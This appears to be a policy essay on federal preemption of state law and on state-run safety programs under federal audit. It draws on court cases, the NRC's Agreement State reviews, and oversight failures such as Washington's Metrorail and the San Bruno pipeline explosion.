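Suppose a battery meets the 80°C standard but still burns down a garage, and the owner persuades a jury that a careful manufacturer would have set the limit at 70°C. That verdict would pressure the manufacturer much as the state's rule would have. Whether the owner can bring the suit depends on the wording of the preemption clause, how closely the agency examined the product, and why it chose its standard.

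The Department of Transportation's reasons mattered most in two cases about the same federal standard for protecting people in car crashes. The driver in *Geier* (2000) hit a tree in a 1987 Honda that had seat belts but no airbag. For that model year, the standard required automatic protection in only about 10 percent of a manufacturer's cars and let the manufacturer choose the type. Five of the nine justices concluded that the department had deliberately sought a gradual introduction and a mix of devices, partly to win public acceptance. They reasoned that a legal duty to put airbags in every car would have defeated that plan.

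The passenger in *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) died in a minivan seat that had only a lap belt. The standard allowed either a lap belt or a lap-and-shoulder belt in that position, so Mazda argued that *Geier* protected its choice. The Court rejected this argument without dissent. The department had allowed lap belts mainly because shoulder belts did not seem worth their cost, and it had no particular wish to preserve the manufacturers' choice.

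The battery owner's suit would fail, as the one in *Geier* did, if the agency had explained that manufacturers needed freedom to choose limits up to 80°C, for example because early shut-offs would leave home medical equipment without power. The suit could probably proceed if the agency had simply considered 80°C an affordable minimum standard. An agency can prevent years of litigation by stating in the rule whether it wants to preserve manufacturers' options.

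*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), by contrast, depended on the medical-device clause. A catheter burst in a patient's artery during heart surgery. The FDA had approved that catheter through its most demanding process, which took an average of 1,200 hours per application. The Court held, eight to one, that a duty under state injury law is a state "requirement," so the patient could not argue that the device should have been safer than the FDA demanded. A patient can still sue over a violation of the FDA's own requirements. In 1996 the Court had allowed a suit over a pacemaker that the FDA had cleared, after a much shorter review, because it was similar to devices already on sale. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting in *Riegel*, doubted that Congress, in a law it passed to protect patients, had meant to deprive them of most remedies.

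A year later, the Court reached a different result for prescription drugs. Diana Levine, a musician in Vermont, lost her forearm to gangrene after an anti-nausea drug entered an artery during an injection. The FDA-approved label warned of the danger but did not rule out that method of injection. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court upheld her verdict against the manufacturer, six to three. Congress had written no express preemption clause for prescription drugs, and FDA rules let the manufacturer strengthen a warning immediately and seek approval afterwards. The manufacturer could have won by presenting "clear evidence" that the FDA would have rejected a stronger warning. The FDA had asserted in 2006 that its labeling decisions displaced such suits, but the Court gave this no weight, partly because the agency had reversed its earlier position without giving the states a chance to comment.

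Under these decisions, an injured patient can often sue over a drug but not a catheter, even though the same agency reviews both. Because makers of generic drugs cannot change their labels on their own, a patient's right to sue over a poor warning can depend on whether the pharmacist supplied the brand-name version. Drafters who want a uniform design standard also need to decide whether people can sue over products that meet it.

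### Displacing state law without regulating anyone

Under *Murphy v. NCAA*, the 2018 sports-betting case, Congress can preempt state law only through a statute that rests on one of its listed powers and regulates private parties. The 1992 statute in dispute prohibited states from authorizing sports betting but did not make the betting itself a federal crime. When New Jersey legalized sports betting, the sports leagues sued and argued that the statute was ordinary preemption. The Supreme Court disagreed because the ban imposed no duty on private parties and gave them no right.

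The wording of a clause does not settle whether it is valid. The 1978 airline law is worded as an order to the states, but the Court accepted it because in effect it gave airlines a federal right to set their own fares and routes, subject only to certain federal constraints.

A clause under which "a manufacturer may sell any home battery that meets the federal standard" would therefore be safe. A clause that only barred states from "enact[ing] any law on home batteries" would invite a legal challenge, although the government could defend it as giving manufacturers a right to sell free of state regulation. Nobody knows how much federal regulation a court would require before accepting that defense, so including some in the statute would be simpler.

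### When Congress has stepped in

Fu and Phillips-Robins identify three main reasons Congress has preempted state laws on new technologies: to stop conflicting laws from fragmenting a national industry, to keep one state from imposing its preferences on the others, and to use federal expertise.

Carmakers opposed California's limits on vehicle emissions in the early 1960s, then argued that California was a special case. They asked for national standards only when states such as New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that the best time for a compromise is after conflicting laws have started to multiply but before they become entrenched. By then an industry may fear many state rules more than one strict federal rule, and accept regulation it would otherwise fight.

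Vermont is the clearest case of a single outlier. In 2014 it passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after the law took effect in 2016, President Obama signed a statute that barred states from requiring such labels and set a much weaker federal requirement. No other state had such a law in force, but Connecticut and Maine had passed laws that would take effect if enough other states joined them, and about half the states had bills or ballot measures pending. Experts broadly agreed that these foods posed no additional risk, and many people thought prominent labels would confuse shoppers.

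Fu and Phillips-Robins infer that Congress should override an outlier state's rule only if the rule is substantively flawed and might become the national standard in practice. The second condition is fairly easy to check, but the first is harder because people usually disagree about whether the rule is flawed. Some Vermonters, for example, wanted the labels for reasons unrelated to health risks.

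In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) draws similar conclusions from the history of electricity. Cities regulated power companies first, and states began to take over in 1907. In 1935, after courts had struck down state regulation of interstate sales, Congress gave a federal agency control of interstate transmission and wholesale sales and left retail sales to the states. Nobody could have designed that division in the 1880s, when a power plant could serve only customers within a few miles. Bullock therefore recommends that Congress preempt fairly narrow categories of state law, and only to the extent that it has adopted a federal policy on the same subject. The airline law was narrow in this way and did not preempt state law on damaged luggage or airport zoning.

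Bullock concedes that premature state regulation can be hard to undo, which is an argument for preempting early, and that a polarized Congress may find it harder than it once did to preempt state laws piecemeal. Congress did act within weeks of Vermont's law taking effect, but this gives only limited reassurance because Vermont had given everyone two years' warning.

### Uniform rules and frozen mistakes

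Supporters of ceilings argue that differing state rules make products more expensive without making them much safer. They also object that a large state can set the design of a product for the whole country, although people elsewhere have no vote there. Finally, they argue that an expert federal agency has presumably already balanced safety against cost, so a state that demands more safety upsets that balance.

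This argument is strongest where variety is itself a hazard, as with warning placards that firefighters in every state must recognize. It is weaker for most design standards, because states tend to copy one another and Congress can cap the number of standards at two instead of requiring a single one, as the California arrangement shows. The agency may also have struck its careful balance decades ago.

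The law professor William Buzbee developed that last point in *Asymmetrical Regulation* (2007), arguing that mistakes in a federal ceiling are harder to correct than mistakes in a federal floor. States can add to a floor that is too low, and juries can penalize companies that do no more than the minimum, but only the federal government can correct a ceiling that is too low. A ceiling therefore locks in the agency's mistakes and any decisions that have become outdated. It also removes a source of information, because state experiments and lawsuits often reveal hazards. And it concentrates lobbying, since an industry that controls the one remaining regulator faces no other check.

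Defenders of uniformity can answer that a federal floor also locks in mistakes, because no state can relax a federal battery limit that is needlessly strict. States make mistakes too, and when a product has one national design, a large state's mistake affects everyone. These objections are fair, and they matter most where excessive caution is itself dangerous, as when it keeps a useful drug off the market. They matter less where a mistake could cause deaths on a large scale, because a needlessly strict rule is usually easier to reverse than a disaster.

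Buzbee's case is therefore strongest for new and fast-changing products, because their regulators know the least about the hazards and are most likely to need correcting. Rubenstein warns that in a period of rapid change, too little friction between federal and state governments can be as dangerous as too much. If Congress still wants a ceiling for such a product, it could set an expiry date. The industry would then have a reason to help keep the federal rule up to date, because it would need Congress to renew the ceiling.

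## Having states inspect and enforce under federal audit

Checking a hospital's radioactive sources or a gas company's pipes takes trained inspectors who return year after year. In the United States, state employees do much of this work. Through state-run programs, a state inspects and enforces in place of a federal agency, or on its behalf, and the agency reviews the state's performance.

Congress cannot order a state to inspect and enforce on its behalf, so it has to make an offer. The offer must specify what authority the state receives, who pays, how closely the state's program must match the federal one (the equivalence test), how the federal agency will check the state's work, and how the agency can resume the work itself (take-back). The program for nuclear materials covers all of these in unusual detail.

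### How a state takes over nuclear materials

Hospitals use radioactive materials to diagnose and treat cancer, and construction firms use them to look for flaws in welds. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses these users except in the 41 "Agreement States," which have signed agreements to do the licensing themselves. The agreements never cover nuclear reactors, exports, or quantities of material large enough to sustain a chain reaction, according to the NRC's *Agreement State Program Policy Statement*.

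States have practical reasons to sign. They already regulate X-ray machines and natural sources of radiation such as radium, so they have staff who understand the hazard. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Agreement States* adds that many states find the extra work profitable because they collect the license fees.

The transfer has five main steps. Indiana, the most recent state to join, completed the last four in eight months.

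1. The governor sends a letter of intent. The state then submits its laws, regulations, procedures and staffing information, along with a draft agreement, and NRC staff review them.
2. The governor certifies that the state's program will protect the public and formally requests an agreement. The NRC received Indiana's request on January 29, 2026.
3. NRC staff publish a draft assessment and the proposed agreement for public comment. For Indiana, the NRC took comments until June 15.
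4. The staff respond to the comments and write a final assessment. If the commissioners approve, their chairman and the governor sign the agreement, which in Indiana happened on September 24.
5. The NRC's authority over the listed materials ends, and the licenses move to the state. Indiana took over about 213 of them on September 30, according to *Indiana Becomes 41st Agreement State, Takes Over Radioactive Materials Oversight* (2026). The NRC planned to keep about 20 others, and it still regulates federal agencies in the state.

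Eight months is short because most of the preparation comes before the formal request. *State Agreement and Liaison Programs Branch Updates* (Giantelli, 2025), a set of slides by the NRC official who runs the program, already listed staff assigned to Indiana and an expected signing in 2026. Connecticut, the 40th state to reach an agreement, needed 11 months from its request in October 2024 (NRC, *Notification of Agreement*, 2025). It took over 104 licenses, while the NRC kept control of the state's two working reactors (Nuclear News, *Connecticut signs agreement with NRC for handling of nuclear material*, 2025).

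A state can take over regulation of some categories of material and add others later, because its agreement lists the categories it covers. The NRC (2026) announced that Wyoming amended its agreement in April 2026 to add radioactive material that companies recover while processing minerals such as rare earths. A state can also hand its program back, as Idaho did in 1991.

Under the 1959 law that created the program, the NRC may train state officials and give them technical help, but it may not pay a state's operating costs. Congress wanted states that joined to become independent regulators. Because the NRC has no operating grant to withhold when a state performs badly, it has to rely on its reviews and the threat of taking the work back.

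### What the reviewers look at

The NRC periodically reviews each program with a team from its own staff and other Agreement States. Giantelli counted 57 team members for the ten reviews of fiscal year 2025, 21 of them from the states. State reviewers know what it is like to run such a program with a small staff, and they can use good ideas from the reviews in their own programs. They may also go easy on colleagues who will someday review them, which is a reason to leave the final decision to someone else.

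The team sends the state a questionnaire, accompanies some of its inspectors to licensed sites, and then examines files and interviews staff. The state can correct factual errors in the draft report. Under the NRC's *Integrated Materials Performance Evaluation Program (IMPEP)* (2019), the directive that governs the reviews, the team rates every program on five performance indicators:

- staffing and training
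- whether inspections happen on schedule
- the technical quality of inspections
- the technical quality of licensing decisions
- the handling of incidents and of allegations that a licensee broke the rules

Another indicator covers the state's laws and regulations. Three more cover the evaluation of radioactive devices, low-level waste disposal and uranium recovery, and apply only where relevant. The team rates each indicator "satisfactory," "satisfactory, but needs improvement" or "unsatisfactory."

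In spring 2025, a team from the NRC, North Carolina and Tennessee reviewed Mississippi's program, which had 222 licenses and the equivalent of 8.5 full-time staff. The team read 24 inspection reports and accompanied two inspectors. According to the NRC's *Mississippi Final IMPEP Report* (2025), the state had carried out 105 high-priority and initial inspections in about two years, and only two were late. The team rated staffing satisfactory even though just one of the four staff inspectors was fully qualified. That rating is defensible because the inspectors' team leader was also qualified, there were no vacancies, and the state had hired extra people, but it shows that a satisfactory program can still depend on very few people.

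### "Adequate" and "compatible"

The ratings lead to two separate findings. A program is "adequate" if it protects public health and safety within the state, and "compatible" if it fits into the national system without creating conflicts, gaps or duplication.

A program is "adequate" if every indicator is rated satisfactory. If one or two indicators need improvement, the reviewers' superiors can choose between "adequate" and "adequate, but needs improvement." They should lean strongly toward "adequate, but needs improvement" if three indicators need improvement or any is unsatisfactory. A program is "not adequate" only if more than one indicator is unsatisfactory and the state cannot reasonably ensure public safety.

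Compatibility depends mostly on the state's laws and regulations. A state generally has three years to adopt a new NRC regulation that the NRC considers necessary for compatibility or safety. Some definitions and standards must be essentially identical everywhere. On other matters, a state can be stricter, as long as it does not block a practice that federal law authorizes and the national interest requires.

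New York shows why it helps to keep the two findings separate. In a 2022 review, the NRC found the state satisfactory on all five common indicators but unsatisfactory on legislation and regulations. The state's inspectors were doing their jobs under outdated or incomplete rules. A single overall grade would have hidden that difference, and slow rulemaking needs a different remedy from careless inspections.

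A Management Review Board of senior NRC managers considers each report, and its chair makes the decision. The Organization of Agreement States, an association of state program officials, sends a representative who joins the discussion but does not vote. The NRC also reviews its own materials program against the same adequacy standard. That makes it easier to ask states to accept the reviews, although in that case NRC managers are judging their own agency.

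According to the NRC, 36 of 40 programs were adequate in fiscal year 2024. The 40 appear to be the NRC's own program and those of the 39 states then in the system. Arkansas, Mississippi, New York and Washington needed improvement, and no state was "not adequate." All the states were compatible except Florida, New York and North Carolina. These ratings measure how well the states run their programs, not how many people were injured by radiation.

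The NRC made the reviews lighter in February 2026. The standard interval rose from four years to five, and consistently strong programs can go six years between reviews. In a draft report that year, the NRC recommended a six-year interval for Minnesota, which had earned satisfactory ratings in consecutive reviews. It also merged the two inspection indicators, moved more of the work online, and stopped requiring a board meeting when every rating is satisfactory. Any board meetings are now closed to the public. The NRC's *Implementation of Integrated Materials Performance Evaluation Program and Management Review Board Efficiencies* explains that the changes save money and that states had asked for more candid discussions.

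Spending less time on strong programs is sensible, but six years is a long interval for a program as small as Mississippi's, which two resignations could leave short of inspectors. A remote meeting halfway through the cycle is supposed to catch such problems. Closing the board meetings is harder to justify. The final reports remain public, but outsiders can no longer hear why the chair accepted or rejected a team's recommendation.

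### From closer monitoring to termination

When a program falls short, the NRC can respond in five increasingly serious ways.

- **Monitoring** is informal and mostly means more frequent contact. The board considers it when two indicators need improvement.
- **Heightened oversight** requires an improvement plan, progress reports and regular calls. The board considers it when one indicator is unsatisfactory or three need improvement.
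- **Probation** is for a state that has failed to fix known problems, keeps adopting rules late, or has not responded to dangerous incidents.
- **Suspension** returns all or part of the state's authority to the NRC for a time. It suits a state that has temporary problems and is committed to fixing them.
- **Termination** ends the agreement.

A state can appeal a decision on monitoring or heightened oversight within seven days. The commissioners must vote to impose probation or anything more serious. The NRC must also give the state notice and an opportunity for a hearing before suspending or terminating an agreement, except when it suspends one temporarily in an emergency.

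Mississippi went through much of this process. In 2022 reviewers found several areas unsatisfactory, and the NRC considered the program in need of improvement and not compatible. One concern was whether the people named on medical licenses, such as radiation safety officers, were qualified. The reviewers told the state to recheck every medical license it had issued since April 2017. In September 2022 the commissioners put the program on probation, only the second time they had done so. They lifted the probation in December 2023 after what the NRC (2023) called significant progress. Mississippi finished the recheck and amended all the affected licenses. In July 2025 the board returned the program to routine oversight.

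That is a fairly good result, since the state fixed its program and the NRC never had to take over 222 licenses. But the fix took almost three years from the start of probation, and the questionable licenses went back five years before that. Escalating in small steps gives a willing state time to recover. It is less suitable for a hazard that could cause a disaster within months, for which the emergency power matters more.

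### Pipelines, workplaces and trucks

Congress designed the programs for pipelines, workplaces and trucks differently, most obviously by paying the states to take part.

PHMSA, the federal pipeline agency, regulates pipelines that cross state borders. A state can take over regulating lines that lie entirely within it, such as the network that brings gas to a city's homes, by certifying each year that it has adopted the federal minimum standards and can enforce them. It may set stricter standards for those lines if the standards are compatible with the federal ones. Nearly every state takes part. States that cannot meet all the conditions can sign a more limited agreement, under which they inspect and PHMSA enforces. Some also inspect interstate lines as PHMSA's agents and report violations to it.

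Workplace safety law gives states more freedom. Under a 1970 law, a state may run its own program, called a State Plan, if its standards and enforcement are "at least as effective" as those of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Twenty-one states and Puerto Rico run plans that cover most private employers, and a few others have plans only for state and local government workers, whom OSHA does not cover. California, for example, adopted a standard to protect outdoor workers from heat when OSHA had no specific one. But a state needs "compelling local conditions" to justify a different standard for products sold across state lines.

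For at least three years after it approves a state's plan, OSHA keeps the power to enforce federal rules in that state while it watches how the plan works in practice. It gives up most of that power only after a further finding, called final approval.

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration pays states to inspect trucks and drivers at the roadside and to enforce state rules that are compatible with federal ones. This arrangement doesn't transfer any federal authority to the states. The agency can still investigate and fine trucking companies itself, and state inspectors can immediately order a dangerous truck or driver off the road.

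| | Nuclear materials | Pipelines | Workplaces | Trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What authority moves | Licensing, inspection and enforcement for the materials listed | Safety regulation of lines within the state | Standards and enforcement for most workplaces | None; state and federal enforcement continue side by side |
| Who pays | The state, often from license fees | Federal grants cover up to 80 percent | Federal grants cover up to 50 percent | Federal grants cover at least 85 percent |
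| Equivalence test | "Adequate" and "compatible" | Federal minimum standards, plus stricter rules that are compatible | "At least as effective" | "Compatible"; rules for interstate trucks must match or have the same effect |
| How the agency checks performance | A review every five or six years, with a meeting in between | Yearly certification and evaluation; scores affect the grant | Yearly evaluation, plus investigation of complaints about the plan | A safety plan with yearly updates, inspection data and program reviews |
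| How take-back works | Suspend or terminate all or part of the agreement | Reject the state's certification | Resume federal enforcement or withdraw approval of the plan | Withhold the grant; there is no transferred authority to take back |

The percentages for pipelines and workplaces are maximums. When Congress appropriates too little, a state has to make up the difference or do less. Many states already pay more than half the cost of their workplace programs. A state that pays most of the cost can more easily ignore a threat to its grant, and may reasonably consider handing the program back to the federal government.

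### Using the money as leverage

In its recent disputes with California, the federal government has enforced its conditions by withholding money. The first dispute was over a federal rule that interstate truck drivers must know enough English to read road signs and talk to officials. Since June 2025, inspectors have been supposed to order drivers who fail a roadside English check to stop driving immediately. In August 2025 the Department of Transportation gave California, Washington and New Mexico 30 days to enforce this. In October it withheld more than $40 million in truck-safety grants from California alone. The department said that about 34,000 California inspections that found some violation had led to only one such order. California replied that its commercial drivers had a much lower rate of fatal crashes than the national average.

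The second dispute began when federal auditors found that California had given some immigrant drivers commercial licenses that remained valid after their permission to work in the country expired. The department threatened to withhold about $160 million in highway funds. In November 2025 California told about 17,000 drivers that it would cancel their licenses on January 5, 2026. Drivers sued, arguing that they should not lose their livelihoods over the state's errors, and the state later moved the date to March 6. On January 7 the department announced that it would withhold the $160 million because California had missed the deadline. The state canceled thousands of licenses in March.

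The threat therefore got California to act on licenses, though later than the department had demanded. The language dispute is a less encouraging precedent, because the department wanted California's inspectors to do more and responded by taking away money that pays for inspections. If the state does not replace the money, inspectors will also do fewer checks for faulty brakes and tired drivers.

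Highway funds avoid that problem, because withholding them does not directly reduce the number of inspectors. The law also limits how much the department can withhold for violations of the licensing rules: up to 4 percent of certain highway funds in the first year and 8 percent after that. But $160 million is only about 0.05 percent of California's annual budget, which exceeds $300 billion, and is far smaller than the Medicaid threat that the Supreme Court found coercive in 2012. A governor who believes that resistance is popular could decide to accept the loss.

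The department can also bar a state from issuing commercial licenses at all, but this stronger sanction is harder to use because it would do far more harm to trucking companies and their customers. A better-designed grant would let the agency redirect a state's money to pay federal inspectors or neighboring states to do inspections on the same roads. The state would still lose control of the money, but the inspections would continue.

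### Choices for a designer

A legislature designing a new program must first decide whether to transfer authority fully to the states or share it with them. Under a full transfer, a company has one regulator, voters know whom to blame, and the federal agency can move its staff to other work. But the agency gradually loses the people it would need to resume oversight. Sharing authority avoids that loss, though federal and state work usually overlaps.

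OSHA's trial period is a good compromise for most new programs. The federal agency keeps its full powers while the state hires and trains people, and gives up those powers after the state has shown that it can do the work. For a hazard that could cause mass casualties, it would be wiser for the agency to keep some enforcement power permanently, even if it rarely uses it.

The next choice is how strict the equivalence test should be. Requiring identical rules makes a state program easy to check but stops states from trying anything better. Requiring a program to be "at least as effective" gives states more room but is much harder to apply. If a state has half as many inspectors as the federal agency would use but fines violators twice as much, someone has to decide whether its program is as effective, and can't do so from the number of inspectors and the size of the fines alone.

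The NRC's separate tests for adequacy and compatibility are the best model. The designer of a new program could require identical rules where differences would affect other states, such as the labels on a shipping container or the format of an incident report, and judge a state's other rules by whether they protect people. The test should cover a state's performance as well as its written rules, because a state can copy every federal rule into its own law and still have nobody to enforce them.

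Finally, the federal threat to take back a state's program has to be believable. Mississippi's program had about 26 licenses for each full-time employee. At that rate, taking back a state with 1,500 licenses would require almost 60 trained people at short notice. The NRC could probably absorb a small state's program, but officials in a large state know that it would struggle to absorb theirs. The problem grows as more states join, because the federal agency needs fewer inspectors of its own day to day but would need more if it had to take programs back.

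A legislature can reduce the problem by paying for a reserve of federal inspectors, or by arranging in advance for other states to lend theirs. The NRC already uses state employees to review other states' programs and encourages states with particular expertise to help one another. Allowing partial take-back also helps, because an agency worried about one kind of license can then take over that kind without taking over the whole program. The arrangement should specify who pays. If fees fund the program, the federal agency should collect them for the licenses it takes back. Otherwise it would take on the state's work without the income that paid for it.

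## How state-run oversight has failed, and what studies of it find

In October 2015 the federal government took over safety oversight of Washington's subway, which a committee of state officials had supervised for 18 years. The committee's failure is unusually well documented because National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigators examined the overseers as well as the trains. Other evidence comes from a pipeline explosion in California, undercover attempts to buy radioactive material, and statistical comparisons of state and federal enforcement.

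### Washington's subway

Since 1997, a state with a subway or light-rail system has had to name an agency other than the operator to oversee the system's safety. The Federal Transit Administration (FTA), which mainly gives grants to transit systems, audits these agencies. Washington's subway, Metrorail, runs through Maryland, Virginia and the District of Columbia, and the three governments oversaw it through a Tri-State Oversight Committee.

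On June 22, 2009, a signaling fault near Fort Totten station made a stopped train invisible to the automatic control system, which then sent the next train a command to accelerate to 55 mph. The collision killed nine people. According to the NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), the committee had little chance of preventing such accidents:

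- Only one of its six members worked for it full time. Even in 2009, when the collision made them much busier, the members together put in about as many hours as three full-time employees.
- It could not set safety standards or make the transit authority follow its own rules.
- Before the collision, its members needed the authority's permission to enter the property they were supposed to inspect.
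- The members worked for the three governments' transportation departments, which could influence their decisions.

As of February 2010, the authority had not finished 48 of its corrective action plans, including nine from 2004. Two of the 48 concerned a 2005 incident near Rosslyn station in which the control system had also failed to detect a train.

Federal auditors knew about many of these problems. The FTA criticized the committee in 2005, and in 2007 it found that the authority was still late with its internal safety audits and that nobody was reviewing corrective plans on time. But the FTA could not reject a state's choice of overseer or set qualifications for the overseer's staff. It could withhold up to 5 percent of certain transit funds from the state or urban area, but the NTSB considered this ineffective because the transit authority itself did not lose the money.

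Congress changed this in 2012 by requiring the FTA to certify each state overseer, and requiring overseers to be financially independent of the transit system and have enough authority and staff. In 2013 the FTA told the committee that it did not qualify, but the FTA had no power to create a better overseer. The three governments promised a new commission, but each had to pass a law to set it up, and Congress could not order them to do so. They had not finished by the end of 2016, according to Hart (2016), *Testimony of the Honorable Christopher A. Hart*, which he gave to a House committee as the NTSB's chairman.

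In the meantime, the old committee stayed in charge. On January 12, 2015, an electrical short circuit filled a tunnel near L'Enfant Plaza station with smoke and trapped a train carrying about 380 passengers. One passenger died and 91 people were injured. The transit authority's written procedure was to stop all trains at the first report of smoke, but its controllers routinely sent trains carrying passengers to look for the source. The NTSB's *L'Enfant Plaza Station Electrical Arcing and Smoke Accident* (2016) blamed poor maintenance by the authority, which had persisted partly because both the committee and the FTA had overseen the authority inadequately.

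In September 2015 the NTSB urged the Department of Transportation to transfer oversight of Metrorail to the Federal Railroad Administration rather than the FTA. The Railroad Administration regulates ordinary railroads and already had track standards, inspectors and strong enforcement powers, but the transfer required an act of Congress. The department replied that it agreed about the problem but had a faster solution, and on October 26 the FTA assumed direct oversight. It inherited more than 200 corrective actions that WMATA had not completed, some from 2008, according to METRO Magazine's *FTA advances WMATA Metrorail safety oversight measures* (2015).

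The department was right about speed, since the transfer took less than a month, but the NTSB had reason to doubt the FTA's capacity. In May 2016 it found that the FTA still lacked the authority, expertise and resources to oversee a transit system directly. That July a train derailed near East Falls Church station, where the rails were 59 inches apart, almost two inches more than the transit authority's limit. The authority's inspectors had reported the rotting ties there in every monthly inspection since January 2015. According to Hart, investigators who asked for a list of track defects awaiting repair received one with 16,828 entries. The FTA had begun special track inspections four months before the derailment, but it had no track standards of its own to enforce.

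The take-back gave Metrorail an overseer that could issue binding orders, and it issued many. But the arrangement was meant to be temporary, and it lasted almost three and a half years. The three governments missed a February 2017 deadline for a certified replacement, and the FTA began withholding some of their transit grants, according to an FTA timeline (2018). The FTA certified the new Washington Metrorail Safety Commission in March 2019. It released about $48.5 million only after that, METRO Magazine reported, and the money went to transit agencies across the three jurisdictions, including some with no connection to the subway.

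Unlike the old committee, the new commission was legally and financially independent of the transit authority, and it had trained staff and enforcement powers. On October 12, 2021, a train with 187 passengers derailed because the wheels on one axle had shifted outward. Five days later, the commission ordered the authority to stop using all 748 cars of that model, more than half its fleet. The NTSB's *Passenger Railcar Wheelset Alert* reports that inspectors then found 20 more faulty wheel assemblies.

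In December the commission found that some cars had returned to service without meeting the agreed inspection criteria, so it ordered the authority to keep every car of that model out of service until it had a better plan. The old committee could not have issued either order. The commission closed both in August 2026, after the authority rebuilt the axles on all 748 cars, trained its mechanics to measure the wheels and started using a more accurate gauge (WMSC's *Acceptance and Close out of 2021 7000-Series Railcar Orders* (2026)).

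Even so, the commission acted only after a derailment. Newsday reported that the transit authority had known about the wheel problem for years but had communicated it poorly internally. The NTSB's chair also criticized the FTA's oversight, according to Railway Age's *NTSB Releases WMATA 2021 Derailment Report*. An overseer with the power to stop trains should also have access to the operator's maintenance data, because that power is of little use if the overseer doesn't know about a defect.

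### San Bruno

In its report on the Fort Totten collision, the NTSB cited the California Public Utilities Commission as an example of a state body that could make and enforce transit safety rules. Six weeks later, a gas pipeline that the same commission regulated exploded.

On September 9, 2010, a Pacific Gas and Electric natural gas pipeline ruptured under a residential area in San Bruno, near San Francisco, leaving a crater about 72 feet long (NTSB's *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011)). The explosion and fire killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes. The company's records described the pipe as seamless, but the section that failed, which had been in the ground since 1956, had a badly welded seam. The NTSB also found that the company was far too slow to shut off the gas.

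The NTSB found that two failures of oversight contributed to the accident. California and the federal Department of Transportation had both exempted existing pipelines from pressure testing, which would probably have revealed the bad weld. The state commission had not noticed the weaknesses in the company's program for finding and managing risks in its pipes.

A federal auditor would have had trouble catching the exemption, because California's rules had the same gap as the federal ones. An equivalence test compares a state with the federal standard, so it can show that the state has fallen behind but not that the standard itself is mistaken.

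A good audit should have caught the second failure. The state commission had the legal power to require the company to do better, and PHMSA, the federal pipeline agency, evaluated the commission every year. The NTSB criticized both regulators, as the Los Angeles Times reported, and asked the Secretary of Transportation to order an audit of PHMSA's supervision of state programs. The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in 2014 that PHMSA managed and oversaw those programs poorly.

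Federal rules also changed slowly. Ten years after the San Bruno explosion, Hall of the NTSB told California state senators that new requirements PHMSA had proposed would not have helped there.

### Fake companies and radioactive material

Audits of state programs mostly rely on files, interviews and visits that staff know about in advance. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, has tested the licensing of radioactive materials more directly. Its investigators have posed as businesses three times and tried to obtain material that a terrorist could use in a "dirty bomb," which uses ordinary explosives to spread radioactive contamination.

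In the first test, which the GAO reported in 2007, investigators invented a company and applied for one license from the NRC and another from an Agreement State, which does its own licensing. The NRC issued a license without basic checks on the company, according to World Nuclear News' *Lapses exposed at the NRC*. The investigators altered the license to remove the limit on quantity, and suppliers agreed to sell to them. The state told them it would visit the company first, so they withdrew that application.

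The NRC and the states then tightened their checks, and the GAO tested them again in 2015. It set up three fictitious companies and rented vacant space for each, two in Agreement States and one in a state where the NRC did the licensing. Each company applied for a radioactive source in category 3 of an international danger scale (category 1 is the most dangerous) that was only slightly too weak for category 2. Two applications failed, but one of the Agreement States granted a license. The GAO reported in 2016 that its investigators had used the license to get commitments from sellers for several category 3 quantities, which together added up to a category 2 quantity.

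For the third test, which began in 2020, the GAO created five shell companies with websites in four Agreement States, according to the NRC. This time the investigators forged licenses. Sellers accepted the forgeries and sent radioactive material to one of the companies. The GAO's *Radioactive Materials* includes photographs of the deliveries from November 2021 and March 2022. The rules did not require a seller of category 3 material to check a license with the regulator that had supposedly issued it. The weakness was in the national verification system rather than in the states' work, and a state with excellent license reviewers would have been just as exposed.

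These tests are little help in judging whether states or the NRC are better at licensing, because the first two involved only five applications. The NRC granted one license and refused one, while states granted one and refused one, and a third state applicant withdrew because of a site visit. The tests are much more useful for finding specific weaknesses. They also show that fixing one weakness can leave another open, because investigators who could no longer easily get a real license succeeded with a fake one.

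### Injuries and deaths at work

Accident reports and undercover tests focus on failures, so they can't show whether state programs do worse than federal ones on average. Workplace safety is a good area for that comparison because state inspectors cover some states and federal inspectors cover others, enforcing much the same rules.

Morantz (2009), in *Has Devolution Injured American Workers?*, compared the two systems in the construction industry. She used records of about 27,000 inspections of large construction firms from 1987 to 1993, a confidential government survey of injuries at firms of all sizes from 1987 to 1998, and a national count of deaths at work from 1992 to 1998. The raw averages conflict:

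| Measure | States with federal enforcement | States that run their own programs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a large firm being inspected in a year | 35% | 42% |
| Serious violations cited per inspection | 1.02 | 0.46 |
| Fines collected per worker per inspection | $71 | $20 |
| Injuries causing lost or restricted work, per 100,000 hours | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Deaths per 100,000 workers | 17.9 | 15.1 |

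State inspectors visited more often but penalized less. Firms in their states might have been breaking fewer rules, so Morantz compared inspections that had found similar numbers of violations in the same year and type of construction. State programs were still 15 to 18 percentage points less likely to collect a fine, and the fines they did collect were about 24 to 30 percent smaller.

She estimates that injuries causing lost or restricted work were about 7 to 15 percent more frequent in states that ran their own programs. Her estimates control for each firm's size, its type of construction work and the year. Fuller versions also control for differences between states, such as how long injured workers must wait for compensation and how many workers belong to unions. The difference came from small and medium-sized firms, with no significant gap among the largest fifth of firms.

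Deaths, by contrast, were about 14 to 18 percent lower in states with their own programs than in similar states with federal enforcement, or one or two fewer deaths per state each year. These estimates exclude vehicle accidents, which safety inspectors can do little about. With vehicle accidents included, the estimates were 11 to 16 percent, but only the largest was statistically significant.

Morantz offers two explanations. Firms facing strict federal inspectors may report fewer injuries to avoid attention, which would make federal enforcement look better than it is. Alternatively, the two styles of enforcement may work on different hazards: heavier fines may reduce everyday injuries, while repeated visits may prevent rarer, fatal accidents. The first explanation is simpler, since an employer can leave a sprained back out of the records much more easily than a death. But no earlier study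 had found that underreporting was worse in states with federal enforcement, and Morantz could not test whether it was. Her death figures are also less detailed than her injury figures, because they are state totals and do not account for firm size.

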